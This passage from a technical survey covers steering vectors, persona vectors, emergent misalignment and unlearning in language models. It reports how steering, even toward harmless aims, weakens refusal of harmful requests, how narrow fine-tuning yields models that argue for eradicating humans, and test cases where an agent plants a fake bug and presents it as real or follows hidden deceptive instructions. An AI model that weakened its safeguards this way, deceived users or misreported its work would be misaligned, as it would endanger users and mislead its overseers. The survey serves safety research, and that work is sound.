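Suppose two activations differ only in their component along a direction d. Adding the same vector to both preserves that difference, but projecting out d removes it, so later computations can no longer use it to tell the inputs apart. Projection does leave an activation unchanged if it has no component along d, whereas addition shifts it anyway. However, projection can produce an unusual activation if the model rarely has a value of zero along d, a problem that the affine version addresses.

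### Side effects across safety-related behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison of these methods in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as *SteeringControl*. They steered three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, towards five targets, one at a time. One target was to answer more harmful requests, which tests how easily steering can undo safety training. The others were to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting the prompt and inventing facts) and two kinds of bias (relying on stereotypes and agreeing with toxic statements about groups).

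They then tested each steered model on 17 datasets. Besides the possible targets, these covered:

- social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations to keep the user engaged;
- reasoning, in easy and expert-level multiple-choice questions;
- belief in common misconceptions, and "sneaking", which means subtly changing the stance of a text while rewording it;
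- moral judgement and political views.

Of the five steering methods, ACE and a version of difference in means (DIM) project a direction out, while CAA, PCA and linear artificial tomography (LAT) add a vector. LAT applies PCA to differences between randomly paired activations. DIM changes every layer and token position, whereas CAA changes one layer and only the positions after the user's instruction. The comparison therefore ranks whole methods and cannot show which part of a method makes it better than another.

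For each recipe, Siu and colleagues searched the middle layers and, where applicable, strengths from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much, then chose the remaining setting that did best on the target. Without this filter, side effects increased sharply in most cases and often more than doubled.

Their entanglement score summarises the changes on every dataset outside the target:

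entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²).

This score measures changes in behaviour, whereas "entanglement" elsewhere means shared structure inside the model. It also counts improvements and declines in the same way. If performance on one of four other datasets falls by 20 points and the rest stay the same, the score is √(400/4) = 10. It is also 10 if performance rises by 10 points on two datasets and falls by 10 on the other two. When the target is one kind of hallucination, an improvement on the other kind therefore raises the score, although most developers would welcome that improvement.

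Siu and colleagues divided the improvement on the target by this score. The ranges below cover the three models, and higher is better.

| Method | Answering harmful requests | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 6.0 to 9.4 | −1.0 to 1.2 | 2.0 to 4.1 |
| DIM | 4.5 to 6.5 | −0.7 to 0.5 | 5.2 to 6.8 |
| CAA | 0.0 to 0.9 | 0.0 to 0.8 | −0.4 to 4.1 |
| PCA | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.7 | 1.8 to 5.2 |
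| LAT | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 | 1.4 to 8.7 |

The DIM range for harmful requests leaves out Gemma because no setting passed the filter. The entanglement score cannot be negative, so a negative ratio means steering moved the target the wrong way. A ratio can be high even when the effect is small. LAT's ratio for bias was above 7 in two models, but no method improved bias by as much as 20 percent.

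Social behaviours and normative judgement (morality and politics) changed most regardless of which behaviour was targeted, with average scores above 10 in Llama and around 5 in the other two models. The largest loss on a social behaviour was 76 percent. Models steered to answer harmful requests consistently became more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Social behaviours were also the most sensitive to this kind of steering in two smaller Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

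Reasoning changed little in all three models, with scores below 2. But the models only had to produce a single answer token in these tests, and written mathematics seems less robust. Raj's vectors lowered GSM8K scores by about 10 points, and Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found losses of 3 to 7 points on the same test in Llama-3.1-8B. The stability that Siu and colleagues report may therefore not extend to tasks where a model has to work out its answer in writing.

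Other side effects depended on the model. Steering models not to contradict the prompt moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering them to answer harmful requests severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgement in Llama but had negligible effects on both in Qwen. With DIM, it even reduced sneaking in Llama and Qwen. So steering a model to answer harmful requests does not necessarily make it worse in every other way.

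Steering vectors made for the same purpose by different methods can have different side effects, even in the same model. In Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced invented facts, but PCA also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while CAA increased them.

Steered Llama models failed to give a valid option on 67 percent of the political questions, and Gemma models on 35 percent, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead of reading the models' answers. This measures the models' political leaning better, but users would still see the invalid answers, which are also a side effect.

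### Harmless aims that weaken refusal

Those experiments were meant to make models answer harmful requests. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, examined the more worrying case in which a developer has a harmless aim and uses only harmless data. They made two vectors for each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

The first vector was meant to reduce needless refusals. Its examples were 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a compliant reply. The second was meant to make models produce valid JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. It came from the difference between prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON.

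Both had the intended effect. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 9 to 6 percent in Llama-2, from 2 to 0 percent in Llama-3 and from 18 to 1 percent in Gemma. The share of valid JSON rose by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Both vectors also weakened refusal of harmful requests in all three models, even when the harmful purpose was undisguised. The compliance vector weakened it more. In one case, a model that had refused nearly all the harmful requests answered more than a third of them once steered. Known jailbreaks also succeeded more often against the steered models. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

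The result for the compliance vector is not very surprising, since it was meant to make refusals less likely and its examples did not distinguish the refusals that should be kept. The JSON vector is stronger evidence of a hidden side effect, because a file format has no obvious connection with safety. However, all three models are fairly small and old, so these results do not show how large the effect would be in current commercial models.

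In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues reduced the problem by including harmful requests in the data for the compliance vector. Goyal and Daumé also added such requests but found that they made little difference to jailbreak resistance. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results may not directly contradict each other, but better data is not a dependable remedy.

### Three explanations for weaker refusal

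The vector may overlap with a direction that the model uses to decide whether to refuse. It may make the model more compliant in general, by making a cooperative opening more likely. Or it may carry activations outside their normal range, so that the computations behind refusal stop working properly. In their simplest forms, these explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Reversing the vector | Effect on harmless requests | Another vector of equal length |
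|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a safety direction | Strengthens refusal | Depends on what the direction represents | Weakens refusal only if it overlaps too |
| General push towards compliance | Strengthens refusal | Fewer needless refusals | Weakens refusal only if it favours compliance |
| Activations outside their normal range | Weakens refusal again | Worse answers in general | Does similar damage |

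#### Overlap

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the first explanation with vectors for nine behaviours in six models. It measured each vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Unsafe answers became more common with vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction and less common with vectors that pointed along it. In the main test, this similarity accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in unsafe answers in five models, but only 2 percent in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

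The similarity predicted the effect better than the behaviour's name did. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models more resistant. Reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects, as the overlap explanation predicts.

But when Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the average effect on safety shrank by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. If that direction were the only cause, the effect should have disappeared. They suggest that refusal also depends on other directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The 67-behaviour experiment by Ong and colleagues also showed that cosine similarity is a poor predictor of side effects in general, so its success in predicting effects on safety may be specific to refusal.

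Li and Kasneci used an optimiser to find the responsible direction instead of assuming they knew it. They searched for a direction whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusals while keeping the intended effect and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. They then removed it and rescaled the vector to its original length. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests, averaged across three steered behaviours and seven test conditions.

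| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept 88 percent of the intended effect in the larger Qwen model and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. A vector can therefore have the same length as the original and a similar effect on its target without weakening refusal. This is good evidence that a vector's length alone does not explain why refusal weakens.

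If removing a learned direction from a steering vector restores refusal, that is only limited evidence that the direction caused the damage. Suppose the target behaviour depends on a vector's component along (1, 0), and refusal on its component along (0, 1). The steering vector (2, −1) then raises the target by 2 and lowers refusal by 1. Removing exactly the harmful part leaves (2, 0), which has no effect on refusal. But if the learned direction is (0.6, −0.8), removing the part along it leaves (0.8, 0.6), or about (1.8, 1.3) after rescaling to the original length. This vector still raises the target, but it now strengthens refusal. Something similar probably happened in the Qwen models, where unsafe answers became rarer than before steering. The correction may have strengthened refusal there instead of only removing the cause of the damage.

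The learned directions for different behaviours were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. Removing their average from the vector for another behaviour, sycophancy, reduced the rise in unsafe answers from 10.6 to 4.7 points. So the damage seems to have some shared structure behind it, but not a single direction that a developer could always remove.

#### Compliance

Xiong and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens of a reply, which usually determine whether the model refuses or helps. Because the model generates each token from the text before it, a cooperative opening makes a harmful answer more likely. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions, and about 60 percent of the steered harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line. But the plotting method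 distorts distances, so crossing that line does not mean that the model treats a request as harmless.

This account is partly compatible with overlap. If the vector overlaps with what a computation that detects harmful requests reads, that overlap could affect the reply by changing its opening words. Only the claim that the model becomes more compliant with everything leads to a prediction that differs from overlap's.

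Results on harmless requests give that claim mixed support. When Li and Kasneci steered Llama-3.1-8B towards any of their three behaviours, needless refusals on borderline prompts fell as unsafe answers rose. But steering the same model away from corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised needless refusals by 6 points, while unsafe answers also rose by 6 points in one of the seven conditions. A uniform push towards compliance cannot explain both increases, because it would reduce needless refusals.

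#### Activations outside their normal range

Llama-3.1-8B also provides the best evidence for the third explanation. Steering with either sign weakened its refusals, whereas in the Qwen models one sign did most of the damage. A simple overlap with one safety direction would make one sign safer than the other. However, removing a single learned direction largely restored Llama's refusals for both signs, so the results fit a large movement either way along a few sensitive directions better than general damage from a large push.

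Xu and colleagues assume that text gets worse as activations leave their normal region, but they did not test refusal. The JSON experiment suggests that refusal can weaken without activations leaving that region. Xiong and colleagues added just enough of the JSON vector to bring each activation to the average value along that direction for prompts with a JSON instruction. Refusal still weakened, although a value that is normal for those prompts could be unusual in combination with a harmful request.

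Steering with random vectors would be a more direct test. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions weakened refusal, a result that is hard to explain by compliance or by overlap with one particular direction. Neither Li and Kasneci's main comparison nor the one in *Steering Externalities* includes random vectors of matching length, so it is unclear how much of the damage in these experiments any vector of that length would have caused.

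## Changing character traits that govern many behaviours

When developers change a character trait such as honesty, they usually want behaviours beyond the target to change too, although most of the steering experiments counted such changes as side effects. Developers cannot write a training example for every situation in which an assistant might mislead someone, so the examples they do write have to affect situations they did not foresee.

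The four groups of test questions still apply, but more questions fall into the entailed group. If training makes a model admit that its code fails a test, the model should also tell a customer about a product's faults. It should still be able to write convincing lines for a liar in a play, which is a close neighbour.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*, and *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to build one. Researchers prompt a language model to answer a set of questions as a character with the trait, and then as one without it. A second model discards answers that do not fit the role. The researchers then run the model they want to change on both sets of answers. As with other steering vectors, they take the difference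 between the two sets' average activations. They average over all the answer tokens and calculate a separate difference for each layer.

The answers are free text, so the vector cannot include a preference for an answer letter. It may still include other differences between the two characters, such as rudeness.

To monitor a trait, an engineer projects activations onto its vector. If the vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If fine-tuning moves the activation to (2, 3), the projection rises to 3.6, which may mean the trait has grown stronger. Chen and colleagues also used projections to screen training data before fine-tuning. As with a probe, a high projection does not prove that the trait affects the answer.

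The standard recipe does not work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the recipe failed to extract one direction from a model, but the researchers recovered it by transferring a persona vector from a related fine-tuned version. Failure to find a vector is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the trait.

### Adding a trait during training to prevent it

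An engineer can subtract a persona vector, like any other steering vector, while people use the model. In preventative steering, the engineer instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

Suppose a model's activations have a value of 1 along the trait direction, and the training examples are easiest to produce at a value of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the value reaches 3. If the engineer adds 2 during training, the value is already 3, so the examples put no pressure on the weights to raise it. Once the engineer removes the vector, the value is 1 again. The same arithmetic covers other cases:

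| Value the examples favour | Added during training | Model's own value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | +2 | 1 |
| 1 | +2 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 5 |

Real training has many other ways to fit the examples, so the table gives only the direction of the expected effect.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, compares the two methods on a harmless task. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer conversations for each. Because the model's earlier training supports these facts no more than it supports invented ones, learning to state them might make the model more willing to invent facts.

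Both methods could bring the hallucination score back to its level before training, about 20 out of 100. Their effects on what the model had just learned were very different:

| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Steering during use, hallucination at baseline | 37% |
| Preventative steering, hallucination at baseline | 79% |

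Steering during use also substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU, while preventative steering preserved it. This is probably because subtracting a vector during use disturbs computations the model already learned, whereas the weights can adapt to a vector present throughout training. Preventative steering still lowered the score on the new facts by 14 points. The hallucination score was based on only 20 questions.

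The researchers also tried preventative steering while training on good medical answers, which do not encourage any of the unwanted traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero, consistent with the third row of the first table. Less sycophancy is probably welcome, but a model that never invents anything may also decline to answer questions it could get right, and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU would barely reveal this.

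### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make money and argued for eradicating humans. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone could not explain it.

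The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that in the original study, 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with the top 1,000. They identified ten features where adding any of them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

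The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others represent sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns these characters from its original training text. Strengthening one of them makes the bad examples more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also makes the model behave badly on other subjects. If so, the persona is a hub representation.

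*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Erosion may still contribute to misalignment in models that have had safety training.

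Small amounts of data had large effects, both in causing misalignment and in reversing it. Broad misalignment appeared once a quarter of a health dataset or three quarters of a code dataset was wrong. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the data was wrong, before behavioural tests detected any misalignment. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5 percent, even though the original bad examples were all code.

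### Replications in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main steps in four open-weight models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35 percent of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1 percent after fine-tuning on good answers. Strengthening one "jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent, more than any of the harmful datasets did. Steering could also bring the rate in misaligned models back down to about 1 percent.

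Only a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected could induce misalignment, but random features from the same pool almost never did. Features that strongly induced misalignment did not always suppress it well.

Nadaf tested whether the shared structure exists before any bad training. He gave an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code and sports. These subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

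Nadaf then projected the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5 percent. Adding the subspace to the unmodified model raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4 percent.

The model also failed to learn the narrow task, as its score for giving bad advice in the training subject fell from 0.902 to zero. The projection may therefore have blocked all bad advice, instead of only preventing effects beyond the training subject. Projecting the subspace out after fine-tuning was less effective, removing only 36 percent of the misalignment.

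Subtracting a direction during training can increase the trait that the subtraction is meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misalignment direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion one. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise the rate in either model. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtracted vector, as in the last row of the preventative steering example. Projection makes this compensation harder because it removes whatever value the weights produce along the direction.

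### Disagreement about a general "evil persona"

The evidence that directions related to character can cause misalignment is strong, but it is less clear that one persona accounts for all of it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads more to prompts that are closer to the training data. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activation of each of 822 real user prompts lay from the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict which questions would draw misaligned answers.

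In three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain some of the correlation. The insecure code dataset did not show this pattern, so open-endedness cannot fully explain the correlation.

When Li and colleagues told models to be evil, the average correlation fell almost to zero. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another. An explanation based on persona features is also compatible with one based on distance from the training data, since prompts near that data may activate the strengthened features most.

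Misalignment directions from different datasets do not always match, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a single persona. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.3 percent. Drake and Eberstadt likewise found that a medical model's own direction accounted for about half of its misalignment, while removing a direction from code training did not help. A persona vector that corrects one version of a model may therefore be useless or harmful in another.

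The format of the data also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, which roughly halved the misalignment on average. Vetter and colleagues found that web texts about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same texts did.

Asking a model about its character is a poor test of whether a trait has changed. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned.

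### How much conduct changes

The broadest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. Their score for each behaviour is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If deception rises from 60 to 80 percent, Δ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because half of the possible increase has occurred.

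Average scores ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The two newest models had the lowest scores. However, because of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, LoRA reached the attention weights in only a quarter of its layers, so the model may be less resistant than it looks. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, which may explain part of its high score.

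Models with the same overall misalignment rate often behaved differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who checks only the overall rate could miss a large rise in deception.

Low rates of misalignment need particular caution because training data with no malicious content can also produce them. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on toilet humour, and 5.9 and 4.5 percent of coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the security-course control's behavioural result. Insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and the same code with an educational purpose led to 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

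Quick recovery may be partly an artefact too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in the length of the training answers explained most of this effect. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. OpenAI's figure of 120 examples should not be taken as a general estimate of how much correction a model needs.

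### Training what a model would say on reflection

A developer can also use shared representations to spread good behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces counterfactual reflection training, which is based on the idea that a model reasons with representations of things it might say. If so, changing what the model would say if asked to reflect should also change what it does when it isn't asked.

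Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, cut each transcript off at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The same model answered with a reflection on the task, written with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the reflections, not on better ways of carrying out the tasks.

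The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one in the code. The model had to summarise its progress and was not asked to reflect. On a scale from 0 (admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

The second test used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to deceive a user, for example by exaggerating a legal risk to increase fees. A score of 1 meant the model promoted the hidden agenda, and 0 meant it refused and told the user. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. These role-plays look quite different from interrupted agent tasks, so the result is good evidence that the training affected the model's behaviour in new situations.

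After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the J-space while the model read the test prompts. To find out whether these concepts caused the improvement, the researchers removed their J-lens vectors from both versions of the model:

| Test | Version | Normal score | Concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabrication | Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
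| Deception | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deception | Trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the fabrication test, removing the concepts erased most of the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The evidence from the deception test is weaker, because removing the concepts made both versions more deceptive and shrank the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the improvement on that test must depend on other concepts, or on changes that the lens does not detect.

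All the role-plays contained a deceptive instruction, so they do not show whether the trained model would also disclose harmless instructions that a business had good reason to keep private. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how broadly the method generalises, or whether it can instil more specific dispositions.

### When a shared trait is worth changing

When many behaviours depend on one trait, a small correction to that trait can improve many of them. Training on secure code improved GPT-4o's answers about subjects other than code, and written reflections made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest in role-plays. If every situation had its own representation of honesty, a developer would have to find and correct each one.

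Errors in training data can affect as many behaviours as a deliberate correction, which developers usually test. Developers are less likely to look for errors, and a batch of bad medical answers may enter a dataset unnoticed. Broad training on a trait is therefore easier to justify when the developer can check the data closely and has tests well outside the training subject. Monitoring persona features during training may help, since bad data changed the toxic persona feature before it changed behaviour.

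A correction can improve safety scores and still damage legitimate uses of the same representation, such as writing fictional villains. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights that misaligned models had in common. This slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers. But when a prompt asked for a bad character, it also reduced the model's preference for convincing portrayals from 9.3 to 3.5 on a log-probability scale. The same restriction on random weight directions left that preference at 9.6.

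A broad correction can also leave the original fault in place. Training GPT-4o on good health advice removed nearly all of its general misalignment, but it still wrote more insecure code than a model corrected with secure code. Developers who correct a trait therefore need to retest the narrow behaviour that first went wrong, as well as the broader behaviour they hoped to improve.

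## Removing knowledge

A model with a better character may still contain knowledge of how to make a toxin, which a user can extract by getting past its refusals. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge so that a jailbreak can't reveal it. Most methods train the model further on the forget set and add a second loss term to protect the retain set. But the retain set is only a sample of what the model should keep, so knowledge that shares structure with the target has no direct protection unless the sample covers it.

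### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, and minimise

L = (average of −log p on the retain set) − λ × (average of −log p on the forget set),

where λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. Another common version replaces the retain term with a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on retain texts.

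The forget term uses gradient ascent to raise −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it grows as p approaches 0, whereas in ordinary training it shrinks as p approaches 1. Because −log p also has no upper limit, the weights keep changing after the model has stopped producing the answer.

Some newer methods weaken the push as forgetting proceeds. Wybitul and colleagues used weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies each token's loss by p^α. With their α of 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.9, and 0.25 for one with probability one in a million. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses the loss

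−(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), and β sets how quickly the push fades. With β = 1, the push drops to 18 percent of its starting strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as before.

Stopping in time does not prevent damage elsewhere, because every step changes weights that other knowledge also uses. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, calculated the spread for a linear model that predicts a number from a list of features. If the deleted example has features f and another example has features q, gradient ascent changes the prediction for q by

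(q·f)/(f·f) × (the change in the prediction for f).

This fraction is the same as the one in ROME's leak formula when C is the identity matrix. Suppose f = (1, 0) and the step size is 0.1, which makes the error on the deleted example grow by a factor of 1.2 per step. After ten steps, an error of 1 has grown by 5.2 to 6.2. The prediction for an example with features (0.6, 0.8) then changes by 3.1, and the prediction for one with features (0.3, 0.95) changes by 1.6. The extra squared error, compared with a model retrained without the deleted example, grows with the square of the overlap, so it is about four times as large for the first example as for the second. In a language model, the gradients of two texts correspond to f and q, at least for small steps.

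### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) ignores the model's answers and scrambles its activations. Its loss is

L = ‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

averaged over tokens. Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, x_f is a forget text, x_r is a retain text and h₀ is the original model's activation. The first term pulls activations for forget texts towards a random direction u, scaled by c. The second holds activations for retain texts in place. Wybitul and colleagues set c to 20 and α to 100, and trained only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two before it.

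Every later computation that reads the scrambled activation gets a meaningless input, whether it would have produced instructions for making a weapon or a definition of a virus. The side effects therefore depend on which harmless texts the changed weights also scramble. Suppose the input to those weights is (1, 0) for a bioweapons passage, (0, 1) for a cooking recipe in the retain set, and (0.8, 0.6) for a harmless virology text. If the weights learn to add a large vector δ for the passage and nothing for the recipe, they add 0.8δ for the virology text. The retain term is still zero, because the retain set contains no virology.

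Adding the virology text to the retain set would not help in this example, because a linear change in two dimensions that leaves both the recipe and the virology text unchanged must also leave the passage unchanged. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which give more room to separate texts, but only along directions in which the texts differ.

### Training models to share less

If this reasoning is right, unlearning should do less damage in a model that keeps the two bodies of knowledge further apart. Wybitul and colleagues tested this with their six Wikipedia models, each with 254 million parameters. They divided the articles into biology (the forget set, 3.7 percent of the tokens), adjacent subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else (the retain set).

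Their training method, selective gradient masking, reserves a few parameters for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. It treats each training text in one of three ways:

| Text | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| All biology articles | Only the biology parameters learn |
| A random 10 percent of other articles | The biology parameters are off, and the rest learn |
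| The remaining 90 percent | All parameters learn |

One model used ordinary training throughout, and the others used masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps. More masking separated biology further from the other subjects on all three measures of overlap between final-layer activations, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent. The retain and adjacent subjects also moved apart, but three to four times less.

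The researchers then applied WGA, RMU and weight divergence regularization (WDR) to every model. WDR trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights:

L = (average of −log p on the retain set) − λ × (root-mean-square change in the weights).

This method never uses the forget set. The model's knowledge of biology fades because the method does nothing to preserve it. None of the methods had information about the masking, and the biology parameters remained in the model.

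The table compares how much unlearning raises the loss on other text at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. An increase of 0.4 makes the model's perplexity on biology about 1.5 times as high.

| Method | Cost on retain text, ordinary model against most separated models | Cost on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
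| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as high, error ranges overlap | Same order, error ranges overlap |

The WGA results are the most persuasive. The 0, 20 and 40 percent models form one cluster and the 60, 80 and 100 percent models form another, which matches the jump in separation. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small numbers, since its harm to retained knowledge was about a hundredth of WDR's. The RMU results also include an exception, the 20 percent model, which did about as well as the most separated models.

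Masking also forces knowledge of biology into a few parameters, so an unlearning method may do less damage because its target is concentrated, even if the activations overlap as much as before. The models had different losses before unlearning, so a rise of 0.4 may not correspond to removing the same share of each model's knowledge of biology. The researchers trained only one model at each level of masking. They repeated the unlearning runs with five random seeds, but that cannot show how much two models trained in the same way would differ.

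An earlier study varied the data instead. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, kept each image classifier fixed and chose forget sets with low, medium or high entanglement. Their score is

ES = (V_R + V_F) / [½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²)],

where V_R and V_F measure the spread of the retain and forget activations around their own means, μ_R and μ_F, and μ is the mean of all the activations. Suppose each activation is one number, with retain examples at 0 and 2 and forget examples at 4 and 6. Both spreads are 1, the means are 1, 5 and 3, and the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the forget examples to 1 and 3 raises it to 2/0.25 = 8.

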